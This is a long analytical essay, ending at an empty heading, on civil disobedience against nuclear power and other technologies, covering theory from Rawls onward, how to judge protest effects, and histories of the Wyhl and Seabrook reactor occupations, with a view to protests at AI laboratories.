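# Civil disobedience against nuclear power, genetic engineering and other new technologies, and what it suggests for protests at AI laboratories

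## What civil disobedience is and how its results can be judged

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent and deliberate law-breaking meant to change a law, a policy or a company's conduct. Protesters usually accept arrest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Civil Disobedience* credits the term to Henry David Thoreau, the American writer who went to jail in 1846 for refusing to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico. Gandhi's Salt March and the sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters in the United States later made the practice famous.

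Since the 1970s opponents of new technologies have also used civil disobedience. They have camped on the building sites of nuclear power stations, blocked gates and pulled up genetically modified crops, and since 2024 some have blockaded companies that develop artificial intelligence. In several of these disputes the technology stopped, but it is much harder to establish whether it stopped because people broke the law.

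### The definition and its edges

Most philosophers start from John Rawls's account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the passages collected as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he describes civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act" that breaks the law, usually to change a law or a government policy. By "public" he means that people act openly and give fair notice. By "political" he means that they appeal to a sense of justice they share with the majority, not to self-interest alone. They also accept the legal consequences, which Rawls thinks they must do to be believed. A person who breaks a law and waits for the police gives the majority some evidence of sincerity and shows respect for the legal system as a whole.

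The law that people break need not be the one they object to. Someone who opposes a reactor cannot disobey the decision to build it, because that decision doesn't require her to do anything. She trespasses on the site instead. Philosophers call this indirect disobedience, and nearly all civil disobedience against technology takes this form.

Lawful protest, such as a petition, a boycott or an authorised march, can carry the same message as civil disobedience and differs from it only in being legal. Civil disobedience is harder to separate from direct action, which tries to stop the disputed activity itself, for example by blocking a gate. Rawls distinguished civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction", and under his strict definition a site occupation, in which people stay on the land to prevent building, hardly qualifies. Many later writers find this too narrow. They can point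 to Martin Luther King, who came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them. King's view fits the history of technology protests better, because protesters often use a blockade both to persuade the public and to delay the work. An open, nonviolent occupation can therefore count as both civil disobedience and direct action.

Covert sabotage falls outside the definition of civil disobedience. People who drive spikes into trees at night to stop loggers may act on principle, but they hide, and their main aim is to keep the trees standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups such acts under "uncivil disobedience", a label that leaves open whether they are justified. Theorists disagree about property damage. Some count any damage as violence, others treat it as a separate category, and others accept minor damage with a clear link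 to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. The dispute matters for crop destruction, the pulling up or cutting of genetically modified plants. Protesters who do this in daylight and give their names to the police come much closer to Rawls's definition than those who do it secretly at night. Rawls and most of his successors exclude force likely to injure people, though a few philosophers reject even that limit.

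Scholars also disagree about whether a dispute over technology is a proper occasion for civil disobedience. Rawls wanted to reserve it mainly for clear violations of equal liberty, such as denying a minority the vote. He left most economic and social policy to ordinary politics, because judging it takes statistics, speculative theory and "plain hunch". Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher, applied a similar test to anti-nuclear protesters and found against them, because their case rested on a judgement of policy. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy, and that civil disobedients may pursue the common good. Rawls and Dworkin's objection has some force against anyone whose case rests on a forecast of risk, which a reasonable majority may not share. However, it concerns whether people should break the law and doesn't establish whether doing so works. Rawls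 was also thinking of protests against governments, whereas later scholars include private targets such as banks, factory farms and laboratories.

The Luddites had a serious grievance and targeted a technology, but their campaign was not civil disobedience. They were English textile workers who, between 1811 and 1816, broke machines that they blamed for low pay, bad working conditions and shoddy cloth. Organised bands raided workshops and mills, and owners received threatening letters signed "Ned Ludd", a weaver who probably never existed. In 1812 attackers burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death the same year, some owners had protesters shot, and soldiers and courts put the movement down with executions and transportation to penal colonies. Because the Luddites used a false name, threats and arson, and tried to escape punishment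 (understandably, given the penalty), their defeat is weak evidence about what open, nonviolent law-breaking can achieve.

### How law-breaking could stop a technology

Arrests at a gate can stop a project only if they lead someone with the power to stop it to act differently, so a claim of success should name that person and give the reason. In *Protest and Opportunities*, a study of the American civil rights movement and of anti-nuclear movements in eighteen countries, Kolb complains that researchers in his field often report a correlation between protest and policy without explaining it. He proposes five ways protest can affect policy: disruption, shifts in public opinion, access to political office, court action and international pressure. Kolb deals only with effects on the state. Companies build much of the technology discussed here, so the list also needs to include pressure on customers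 and investors.

The most mechanical way for civil disobedience to affect a project is to delay it. A company that builds a power station borrows heavily before it sells any electricity. Suppose it has borrowed $1 billion at 8% a year. Each month of stopped work then adds about $6.7 million in interest, on top of any payments to idle contractors. A blockade of one afternoon adds little, but the cost becomes serious if protesters hold the site for months, or if a short stoppage leads a regulator or a judge to order a longer one. Delay costs the company little before it has poured any concrete and far more near completion, but the cost of giving up and building elsewhere rises too.

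Law-breaking can also draw attention and recruits. Reporters who ignore a petition may cover two hundred arrests, some of their readers may join, and politicians may notice that opinion has moved. Early results matter a great deal. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist Doug McAdam cites the one-day bus boycott that opened the Montgomery campaign in 1955, which an estimated 90 to 95% of black riders observed. He thinks that if only half had done so, the movement might have ended there, as most would-be movements do when their first action fails. Publicity can also do harm, because a protest that the public comes to see as violent tends to lose sympathy and invite repression.

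Customers, investors and employees can stop a technology without any change in the law. What they can achieve depends on how much the company would lose by giving way. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems, most of which involved complaints, lawsuits or campaigns rather than law-breaking. They found that an institution's own estimate of what it would lose could matter at least as much as the visibility of the challenge. The British government dropped its algorithm for grading school-leavers in the same year as the protests against it, because it had an alternative ready. Google employees helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, a military contract, but their protests against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, failed. Google had signed terms that prevented it from withdrawing its services.

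Protesters can also challenge a technology in court, but getting arrested is an indirect way to do so. A defendant can test only the law she is charged with breaking, and a protester charged with trespass does not dispute the trespass law. She can still use her trial as a platform, and she may plead necessity, the claim that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. A suit over the project's licence or safety review challenges the technology more directly, and residents can bring one without breaking any law. Even a win may take years to have effect. One dispute that Pi and colleagues followed concerned a formula that the state of Idaho used to set Medicaid budgets for care. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, and in 2026 it had still not finished doing so.

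Finally, militants may help moderates gain support or influence. A minister who refuses to meet protesters chained to a fence may agree to meet a conservation society in the hope of ending the protest. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for a change in support for moderate groups caused by more radical ones. McAdam reads the evidence as showing that this effect mostly helps moderates, because radicals attract attention, and moderates look reasonable beside them and find funders and allies more easily. Radicals can also reduce support for moderates if the public blames the whole cause for the radicals' actions. Researchers have since tested both possibilities in experiments.

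### Four levels of result

People who call a campaign successful may mean any of four results. The smallest is that a developer abandons one reactor, or a research institute cancels one field trial, an outdoor planting of a genetically modified organism for research. The developer may then build somewhere else. The second is that one company gives up the technology altogether, which leaves its rivals free to continue and perhaps take its customers. The third is a change in national policy. A parliament may pass a ban, or a government can bring about a de facto moratorium, where approvals stop without a law requiring it and the technology is halted in practice. The largest is a result that lasts for decades, through changes of government, changes in prices and the retirement of the people who fought for it.

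Campaigns do not always reach these levels in order. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the families suing it had settled or won. Results also do not always last. Pi and colleagues describe many of the outcomes they studied as partial or reversible, and note that systems one institution abandons sometimes reappear at another.

Whether protest appears to have had an effect can depend on what is measured. Kolb gives an example from research on American civil rights law. Paul Burstein looked for an effect of protest on the number of legislators who sponsored bills on equal employment, and found none. Wayne Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. For nuclear power, Kolb compares the generating capacity each government planned with the capacity it got. This is a good measure of national policy but of little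 use for judging what happened at any one site.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a planned reactor faces rising costs and a sceptical regulator, and has a 40% chance of failing even if nobody protests. A protest campaign raises that chance to 60%, and the project then fails. To outsiders this looks like a complete victory for the protesters, but their campaign added 20 percentage points to the chance of failure.

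If sixty out of a hundred such projects fail with protest, and forty would have failed without it, then protest made the difference in twenty of the sixty failures, or one in three, provided that it never saves a project that would otherwise have failed. Crediting the protesters with all sixty overstates their effect threefold. An observer who knows only that a project failed cannot tell whether protest made the difference.

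Those 20 points are the effect of the whole campaign, including its petitions, lawsuits and lawful marches. Isolating the effect of the law-breaking requires an estimate of what the lawful part would have achieved alone. If it would have raised the chance of failure to 55%, then the occupation and the arrests added 5 points. But if a clash with the police had turned the neighbours against the campaign and left the chance at 50%, the law-breaking would have lowered it by 5 points, even though the campaign as a whole still helped the opponents.

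Nobody can observe the 40% or the 55%. Researchers have to estimate them from similar projects that met no protest, from the order of events, or from what decision-makers wrote at the time. Each method has weaknesses. For example, a reactor accident prompts protests and also frightens regulators and investors, so protest and cancellation rise together even if neither causes the other. Kolb reports that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts in nuclear programmes, and he criticises the limited treatment in earlier studies of how it could have done so.

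In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison (2023) estimated the influence of protest on a range of technologies, defining influence as the probability of an event with protest minus its probability without. Two of his cases concern outdoor experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. Harvard University planned a trial flight in Sweden for its SCoPEx project. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups published a letter demanding that Harvard cancel it, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison estimates the opponents' influence at 30 to 60 percentage points. His estimate for SPICE, an experiment announced in 2011, is only 10 to 30 points. The SPICE researchers had expected opposition, but they postponed their test before a critical open letter appeared later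 the same day. Several engineers on the project had also applied for a related patent, and the principal scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for the final cancellation.

In both cases a research team dropped an experiment that campaigners had opposed, but the estimates differ by a factor of two or three. They are also one person's informed guesses. Harrison discloses that he spent a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests. His definition of protest includes public advocacy, so the figures estimate the effect of opposition in general. He attributes the effect on SCoPEx to open letters, which break no law.

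### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Historians and activists remember reactors that were never built and crop fields that protesters cleared. They have less reason to remember blockades that police quickly removed, and even less to remember towns where nobody objected. Studying only the remembered cases leads to what social scientists call selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then trying to explain the outcome from those cases alone. Any feature the well-known campaigns share, such as good training or persistent local farmers, will look like a cause of success, even if it was just as common among the failures.

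McAdam and his colleague Hilary Boudet tried to avoid the trap in their book *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012). They began with 20 American communities where a company had proposed a large and environmentally risky energy project, whether or not anyone had objected. They found much less opposition than the famous battles would suggest. Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, and it was short-lived. McAdam counts 28 protests in all, 24 of them in that community, and no arrests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs it would bring.

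Larger samples do not solve the problem if they contain only disputes. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 cases of resistance to energy projects, both fossil-fuel and low-carbon, and finds that more than a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. To judge how much protest contributed, one would need to know how often the same happens to projects that meet no protest. Developers often cancel or postpone projects because they lack money or permits, and protesters may be drawn to projects that already look weak. The figure also counts delays together with cancellations, although only a cancellation ends the project.

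The bias can also hide successes. Kolb observes that comparative studies of anti-nuclear protest repeatedly examine France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, which had large movements and large nuclear programmes. They have neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where by his account opponents prevented the construction of nuclear power stations. Countries with no reactors are left out because they have no famous battles over reactor sites.

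## Wyhl, 1975: a reactor site occupied and abandoned, and the attempts to repeat it

Later campaigns against nuclear power treated Wyhl as proof that an occupation could stop a reactor. Wyhl is a village in south-west Germany, across the Rhine from Alsace in France, and had about 2,700 inhabitants when the state government of Baden-Württemberg chose it for a nuclear power station. In February 1975 protesters occupied the building site in the woods outside the village and held it for more than eight months. The station was never built, but the project formally ended only in 1994, after a long series of court rulings and a change in the electricity forecasts, so it is hard to say how much the occupation contributed.

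### From Breisach to Wyhl

The regional power company, Badenwerk, had first planned the station at Breisach, a town 15 to 20 kilometres upstream. The Kaiserstuhl, a group of hills covered with vineyards, lies between Breisach and Wyhl. At first, its wine growers worried less about radiation than about the weather. They expected steam from two cooling towers, each about 150 metres high, to thicken the fog and keep the sun off their grapes. Many had just invested heavily, with the state's help, in terracing their slopes for machines, as the historian Jens Ivo Engels (2003) describes in *Geschichte und Heimat*.

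By September 1972 opponents had collected more than 65,000 signatures. In some villages nearly everyone signed, including 1,021 of 1,090 voters in Oberrotweil and 889 of 891 in Burkheim, according to Stephen Milder's *Das „Beispiel Wyhl“*, a chapter on the local roots of the protest. About five hundred farmers drove their tractors in a slow procession to Breisach. With a state election approaching, the government shelved the plan. The wine growers had threatened not to vote, according to *Environmentalists Protest the Building of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl*, a 1975 text by opponents in German History in Documents and Images.

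The petition and the procession were legal, and they succeeded only in making the developer choose another site. In July 1973 the radio announced that the reactor would be built in Wyhl. The mayor had lobbied for it because he expected jobs and enough tax revenue to pay for an indoor swimming pool, clubhouses and roads.

Opponents spent the next year and a half on official channels. At a licensing hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped whole subjects and left many people waiting to speak. The opponents walked out, and some came back later with a black coffin marked "Democracy". In November, farmers used tractors to block the roads to a meeting of the governing Christian Democrats until the politicians agreed to talk to them. The opponents then forced a village referendum on whether to sell Badenwerk the land. Before the vote, the state announced that it would expropriate the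 land if the village refused to sell. On 12 January 1975, 55% of Wyhl's voters chose to sell.

Wyhl itself voted narrowly in a way that helped the reactor. Opposition was strongest in neighbouring places such as Weisweil, which would have had the steam without the tax revenue. The occupation had the support of the district, but Wyhl remained divided for decades.

### The rehearsal at Marckolsheim

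Soon after the hearing of July 1974, people in Baden learned that a Munich chemical company planned a lead works at Marckolsheim, about two kilometres away on the French bank. People could understand the danger of lead without knowing any physics, because cows were known to have died near such factories. In August, 21 citizens' groups from Baden and Alsace met in Weisweil and declared they would occupy both sites as soon as building began. This gave the authorities six months' notice of the occupation at Wyhl, which is more than most civil disobedients give and fits Rawls's requirement of openness well.

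The occupation of Marckolsheim began in September 1974. The surrounding villages took turns guarding the site, so farmers could take part without abandoning their work. The occupiers built a wooden hut for meetings and concerts and started a newspaper, which later moved with them to Wyhl. Engels dates the company's decision to give up to January 1975, whereas Rupert Schaab, in the opening essay of *Atom. Strom. Protest*, a collection edited by Lakeberg and Pust, gives 25 February. Many of the people who walked onto the Wyhl site had been at Marckolsheim and knew how to run a camp, but if Schaab's date is right, they were still waiting to see whether that occupation would succeed.

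### February 1975

On 18 February, just after Badenwerk's contractors had started work, about 300 people left a small rally and walked to the clearing. Most were middle-aged farmers and wine growers. Several people, many of them reportedly women whose husbands were in the fields, climbed onto the machines, and within an hour all work had stopped. Participants liked to say afterwards that nobody had planned it. Engels thinks this may have been how it felt to them, but adds that they also wanted to avoid a charge of premeditated law-breaking.

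Early on 20 February hundreds of police arrived and ordered the occupiers to leave. About 150 people had stayed, including wine growers, students, housewives, priests and doctors. They linked arms and sang. The police carried them off one by one, used water cannon and detained 54, according to the chronology in *Wenn ein Kernkraftwerk schlechtes Wetter macht*, teaching materials from the Baden-Württemberg state archive. Historians differ about how rough the clearance was. Milder calls it brutal, while Engels, who describes film of it, sees embarrassed policemen and a strangely calm scene in which an older woman may have been hurt.

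The following Sunday, 23 February, some 25,000 people came to a rally in the woods. Afterwards, the crowd broke through a police cordon and retook the site. About a thousand stayed and built barricades, huts and tents.

The state government did not send the police back, probably for several reasons. A thousand people behind barricades are much harder to remove than 150 people sitting in a clearing. A former army officer at first commanded the defence, and Engels thinks that a police assault would have led to fighting. The police were also reluctant. Many came from the area, and one published a newspaper article under his own name complaining that the state had sacrificed its officers. Engels thinks it likely, though not documented, that indiscipline in the ranks helps explain how the crowd got through on the Sunday.

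Television made a second clearance even riskier for the government. About a week after the first, the national broadcaster ARD showed an hour-long film about the protests in prime time, ending with footage of the police and the water cannon. Hans Filbinger, the head of the state government, had just told the state parliament that communists were using the citizens' groups, but viewers could see that the people in the film were mostly farmers and wine growers. As Milder notes, even the magazine of a staunchly conservative environmental society called the government's claim a plain lie. Filbinger was a Christian Democrat, and another clearance would have set his police on conservative country people whose votes had already worried his government over Breisach. In March an administrative court ordered a provisional halt to building, which left the government with little to gain from clearing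 the site.

### Eight months on the site

The camp brought together people who did not normally deal with each other. Wine growers, fishermen and craftsmen feared for their livelihoods. Teachers, pharmacists, pastors and scientists from Freiburg and the small towns objected to nuclear power in general, while students and apprentices, often on the left, cared most about democracy. Alsatians crossed the Rhine, as Badeners had done for Marckolsheim, and the Alemannic dialect of Baden, Alsace and northern Switzerland served as a common language. Milder argues in a later essay that occupations attract such a mix of people because an occupation is fragmented and hard to define, so people can join without agreeing on what the protest is about.

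Occupiers founded a "people's college" in the woods. It held more than sixty courses, lectures and discussions and invited speakers from both sides, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College. Farmers learned technical arguments that they could later use against official experts. The events also gave visitors a reason to come, and many went home as opponents of nuclear power.

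The occupation stayed largely nonviolent, but Engels found threats against Filbinger and his family, repeated scuffles between opponents and supporters of the reactor, and leaflets that depicted Wyhl's pro-reactor councillors as wanted criminals. The occupiers had also prepared to resist, but the government never attempted a second assault, so it is not known how they would have reacted.

By the autumn the government had agreed to negotiate. The occupiers left the site on 7 November 1975 as a concession, and on 31 January 1976 the citizens' groups, the state and the power company signed the Offenburg Agreement. The state promised to suspend building and commission further expert reports, including studies of the local climate. The state and the company also dropped criminal complaints and claims for damages. In return, the groups promised to use only political and legal means. Although the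 occupiers had acted openly, most escaped the legal penalties that Rawls expected people who commit civil disobedience to accept.

### What stopped the reactor

Neighbouring municipalities and individual residents sued over the construction permit during the occupation. Their suit led to the provisional halt of March 1975, a few weeks after the occupiers had stopped the machines. Without the occupation, Badenwerk would have gained those few weeks of building and little more while the court's order lasted. Nothing in the historians' accounts suggests that the judges ordered the halt because of the camp.

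The occupation seems to have mattered more for the 1976 agreement. A provisional order can be overturned on appeal, and the agreement gave the opponents a separate promise that construction would stay suspended. Engels says that pressure from the site grew so great that the government felt forced to negotiate. This is the best evidence that law-breaking, and not only the wider campaign, delayed the reactor.

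In January 1977 the Freiburg court heard ten days of evidence on the permit itself, from some fifty experts and operators who favoured the station and three critics. That spring it declared the permit unlawful because the design lacked burst protection, a structure to contain the damage if the reactor's pressure vessel ruptured. The court acted as a veto point, a body whose refusal can stop a project, and it objected on engineering grounds. The occupation may have helped indirectly. If Badenwerk had been able to build for two years, the judges would have been deciding the fate of a half-finished power station.

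In 1982 a higher court in Mannheim overturned this legal victory, and 30,000 people demonstrated against its decision. The dispute then went to the Federal Administrative Court. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a later legal filing by opponents of another German reactor, cites that court's December 1985 judgment on Wyhl's first partial permit. By then the government had lost interest. In 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, had unexpectedly announced that the state would not need the station before 1993. The state formally dropped the project in 1994.

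The project was based on very high forecasts of electricity demand. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's entry on Wyhl, *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*, gives a projected growth of 7% a year, which planners meant to meet with eight nuclear plants by 1990. At that rate, demand would have nearly tripled between 1975 and 1990. Filbinger warned that without nuclear power the lights in Baden-Württemberg would start to go out by the end of the 1970s, but this did not happen.

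Falling demand forecasts can stop a power station only before it is built, so Engels treats the delay as central. It lasted until the whole German nuclear programme was in difficulty. Schaab adds that when the state gave up, it saw no other benefit that would justify the conflict it expected. If he is right, the occupation still had an effect years after the camp had gone, because the government feared another one. Späth publicly cited demand, but a politician would be unlikely to admit that protesters had beaten him, so it is difficult to tell how much this fear mattered compared with demand.

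The occupation, the lawsuit and the demand forecasts probably each contributed something the others could not. The occupiers stopped work at the start and pushed the state into an agreement, the court delayed construction for longer, and weak demand removed the reason to resume. Weak demand might have ended the project without any protest, but only if construction had been slow. At Fessenheim, on the French side of the Rhine, construction began in 1971 despite protests, and the plant ran until 2020.

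### Kaiseraugst, Brokdorf and Creys-Malville

Visitors to Wyhl took the idea of occupying a reactor site home, some as far as the United States, where opponents of the Seabrook reactor modeled their first occupation on Wyhl. Milder, in a 2013 article for the Environment & Society Portal, describes how hard the visitors found it to repeat what happened there. They had seen the camp, but not the four years of meetings, petitions and smaller protests that came before it.

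The Swiss protest at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, was hardly a copy of Wyhl, since activists had camped on the planned reactor site for a week as a trial in December 1973, fourteen months before the Wyhl occupation. They belonged to the same network of groups along the upper Rhine and had much the same kind of regional support. When they occupied the site in earnest in the spring of 1975, the Swiss authorities negotiated instead of clearing it by force. The project was abandoned in 1988. Schaab credits the protests, but as at Wyhl, many years passed between the occupation and the outcome. During those years, in 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, a trigger event (an accident or scandal that quickly raises public concern) that would have hurt the prospects of any unbuilt reactor.

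Opponents of the reactor at Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe in northern Germany, were already discussing an occupation in December 1975, a month after the Wyhl camp ended. They tried to occupy the site from 1976 on, but the police had learned from Wyhl and were ready to defend it. The attempts turned into pitched battles, and the reactor went into operation in 1986.

The crowd at Brokdorf was different too. At Wyhl, Freiburg academics had joined a rural protest, but according to Schaab, young and educated people predominated in most of the later German disputes. The protesters' concerns had also shifted from fog and wine to radiation, plutonium and the fear that nuclear power would lead to a police state. The large numbers of police they met seemed to confirm this fear, and both sides became more militant.

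From the beginning, some outside groups had aims other than stopping the reactor. Milder shows how organisations with different aims took up the cause after Wyhl, from young federalists who wanted a united Europe to communists who saw the farmers as recruits for the class struggle. In 1972 a communist group in Freiburg had mocked the wine growers for their meek petitions and limited demands. But those limited demands had persuaded whole villages to sign, and people from those villages later guarded the site.

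At Creys-Malville, in south-eastern France, protesters never established a camp. In July 1977 a large crowd marched towards the building site of Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The police fired grenades to keep the crowd away, killing one marcher. The French state later completed the reactor.

The difference may reflect how much each project mattered to the French state. Superphénix belonged to a national programme that the government was determined to carry out, while a private company from Munich wanted the lead works at Marckolsheim and could take its plans elsewhere. A general French preference for harsh policing does not explain the difference, because the French authorities had treated the occupiers of Marckolsheim more gently than the Germans treated those at Wyhl.

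We cannot tell from these few sites which difference was decisive, because the differences occurred together. Brokdorf had less rural support, better prepared police and more violence than Wyhl, and each of these can lead to the others. Police who expect a battle fortify the site, which attracts people willing to fight and deters farmers with children. Timing also mattered, because nobody in the German government had dealt with an occupied reactor site before February 1975, and no later campaign could surprise the police in the same way.

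In 1985 the Federal Constitutional Court used a case from Brokdorf to strengthen peaceful demonstrators' right to assemble even when others nearby are violent. By then opponents of the nuclear waste site at Gorleben had begun to build their own rural movement, with Wyhl rather than Brokdorf as their model.

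## Seabrook, Diablo Canyon and Shoreham: three American reactors, one tactic, three results

In the late 1970s American opponents of nuclear power began to occupy reactor sites and go to jail in large numbers, using methods partly taken from Wyhl. Their three best known campaigns ended differently. At Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire, one of two planned reactors opened in 1990, about eleven years late, after its main owner had gone bankrupt. Diablo Canyon in California started up in 1985, and both of its reactors still run. At Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, the company finished a reactor for about $6 billion, then gave it up without running it commercially. The protesters did much the same things in all three places, so their tactics cannot fully explain the different results.

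### The Clamshell Alliance

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the state's largest electricity company, expected to build two reactors at Seabrook for less than $1 billion and to have the first running by 1979. Local opponents fought the plan before regulators and in the courts, and a town meeting voted against it. In January 1976 one opponent, Ron Rieck, spent 36 hours on top of a weather tower at the site and became the first person arrested there, according to Maine's Sun Journal. That July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, approved construction anyway. Several groups then formed the Clamshell Alliance to stop the plant by direct action.

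Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, traces the plan to Wyhl. Following a book by an Alliance member, he writes that the Germans got the reactor cancelled by occupying the site for more than a year. They actually left after eight months, and the reactor's fate was still undecided in 1976. Anyone who believed that the occupation alone had won at Wyhl had little reason to value lawsuits. Many in the new movement dismissed legal opposition as "indirect" and held that it had never stopped a plant.

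They also had a nearer example in Montague, Massachusetts, where in 1974 a man toppled a weather tower on a planned reactor site, turned himself in and used his trial to debate nuclear power. The court acquitted him on a technicality, and in 1976 the company postponed the plant indefinitely. Members of his group moved on to Seabrook.

On 1 August 1976 police arrested 18 people for trespassing on the Seabrook site. Three weeks later about 180 more walked in, planted small trees and sang for 75 minutes before the police took them away.

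The Alliance prepared for a larger occupation by requiring every participant to attend a training session of five to seven hours. Trainees acted out confrontations, sometimes playing the police, and formed affinity groups of 10 to 20 people who trained, made decisions and went to jail together. Someone who arrived alone from Pennsylvania or New York would therefore face the police alongside people who knew her and had agreed with her on what to do.

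The Alliance made decisions by consensus, and any member could block a proposal on a serious point of principle. Members with lesser doubts could state a reservation or stand aside. Meetings had a "facilitator" in place of a chair, and a "vibes-watcher" who monitored the mood and whether men were doing all the talking. Downey thinks members valued this procedure as much for its equality as for its results. They saw the nuclear industry as a form of domination and did not want to reproduce that domination among themselves.

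### Two weeks in the armories

On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people approached the Seabrook site from several directions, some of them through coastal swamps. According to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024), they had already given their plans to the police, the National Guard and the company. Few campaigns have met Rawls's requirement of openness so fully. The state's governor, Meldrim Thomson, nevertheless called the demonstrations "a front for terrorist activity" and brought in police from across New England.

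The occupation lasted about a day. On 1 May the police arrested 1,414 people, about three times as many as the state's prisons could hold. At Thomson's urging, judges set bail at $500 each. Most of the protesters refused to pay, so the state had to house and feed them in National Guard armories, drill halls that it used as temporary jails. One participant rode to the Concord armory in the back of a military truck with people from several affinity groups that had been split up, according to the memoir *The 1977 Seabrook Occupation* (Clamshell Alliance, 2024). The detainees used the time for meetings and training, while the state spent tens of thousands of dollars. After almost two weeks, the state released the remaining 550 without bail.

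The arrests made the Alliance famous. Downey counted three dozen similar groups that appeared around the country in the next twelve months, among them the Abalone Alliance in California and the Shad Alliance in New York. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, told the Boston Globe in *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) that Seabrook had "nationalized consciousness about nuclear power" and that its influence on policy-makers "certainly mattered". Wellock worked for the regulator, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters. But he was talking about influence on national opinion, and the company lost very little working time at Seabrook.

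Much of the publicity depended on the state's choices. Some Alliance members later concluded that civil disobedience had worked in 1977 only because the authorities let protesters onto the site and then demanded high bail. New Hampshire learned from this and in later years treated trespass by activists as a minor offence, allowing community service in place of a fine. This made arrests less expensive for the state and less interesting to reporters.

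### The legal rally and the cut fences

The Alliance planned to return in June 1978, and by May more than 5,000 people had completed the training. The state, which did not want another mass arrest, offered the site for a legal three-day rally. By then local landowners, whose fields the protesters needed for camping, had become afraid of what might happen. The Alliance's Coordinating Committee feared losing the landowners' support and had no time to consult everyone, so it accepted the offer.

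Over 20,000 people came, and the event was a great success as a rally. But many members were furious because the committee had broken the consensus rule, construction went on as before, and thousands had trained for an occupation that never took place. The state had allowed a weekend's use of the land to avoid arresting 5,000 people, which suggests that the threat had some force, but it had conceded nothing about the reactors.

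*Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion* (Katz and Hunt, 1984) reports a telephone survey of 144 local residents, carried out just after the rally. Of those surveyed, 83% described the Alliance's recent actions as mostly peaceful, and three quarters agreed that it had a legitimate grievance. On the plant itself, 38% were opposed, 28.5% were in favour and a third were neutral. When asked whether the protests had made local people more opposed to the plant, 42% agreed and 26% disagreed.

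These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had no survey from before the rally, so they could not measure any change in opinion, and they asked people to guess how their neighbours had reacted. Respondents who thought the protest legitimate were also more likely to oppose the plant, but they may have thought it legitimate because they already opposed the plant. Six of the seven places sampled were in Massachusetts, whose residents shared the risk but could not vote in New Hampshire. Above all, the survey followed a rally at which nobody needed to break the law, so it gives no reason to think that arrests would have been as popular.

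The dispute over the rally split the Alliance. Consensus had worked well in the armories, where everyone was locked in together with plenty of time. With its members spread over New England, the Alliance needed at least two months to make a joint decision, and several times a single disruptive member paralysed it. A congress in January 1979 passed none of its 55 proposals. In March more than 150 members spent a weekend reaching consensus that a 90% majority could settle future deadlocks. According to Downey, who was there, people jumped up and hugged each other.

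Even with the new rule, protesters disagreed about what to do at Seabrook. In June an "action faction" proposed cutting through the fence and wearing helmets and gas masks so that protesters could stay on the site when the police tried to remove them. Others thought that cutting a fence was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. The faction formed a separate organisation, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75% majority.

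About 3,000 people tried to break in that October. They faced 400 police armed with tear gas, water cannon and clubs. In *A Weekend at Seabrook* (1979), a Harvard Crimson reporter describes seeing officers spray Mace into people's eyes from inches away. Downey reports no arrests, while other accounts put them in the dozens. In May 1980 some 1,800 people tried again, and 900 police easily held them off. The Coalition wanted to obstruct construction physically, but it never had the numbers or equipment to get past prepared police, and it was unwilling to use violence. By early 1982 both organisations had stopped meeting.

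### What delay costs

By then the company was in serious financial trouble. Until a power station sells electricity, its builder has to borrow even to pay the interest on earlier loans, so the cost of delay compounds. If the builder owes D at an annual interest rate r, a delay of n years adds D × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] to its debt.

The table shows the debt on opening day for a hypothetical plant that needs $1 billion of work over five years, with $200 million borrowed at the start of each year. It leaves out inflation, redesign and payments to idle contractors, all of which would make delay more expensive.

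| Construction history | Debt at 10% interest | Debt at 15% interest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five years, no delay | $1,343 million | $1,551 million |
| Four-year halt after the first year | $1,493 million | $1,852 million |
| Four-year wait after completion | $1,966 million | $2,712 million |

At 10% interest, a four-year halt after the first year of construction adds about $150 million. The same delay after the plant is finished adds about $620 million, because the company is then paying interest on the full cost of the plant. At 15%, the delay after completion adds almost $1.2 billion.

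The example also gives a rough idea of how much a short occupation can add to a plant's cost. With $200 million borrowed at 10%, a lost day costs about $55,000 in interest, and even when the plant is complete, it costs about $370,000. The Alliance's occupations of 1976 and 1977 together lasted little more than a day, so they must have added very little directly to the cost of Seabrook. Regulators held up the plant for much longer. In the autumn of 1976 the regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency rejected its cooling system, a decision that took until 1978 to reverse.

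Delay also costs more when interest rates are high, so it is hard to divide the blame between the two. American interest rates rose steeply around 1980, when Seabrook was far from finished. A year's delay that a company could have afforded in 1975 might have ruined it in 1982, whoever caused the delay.

### Who should pay before the plant runs

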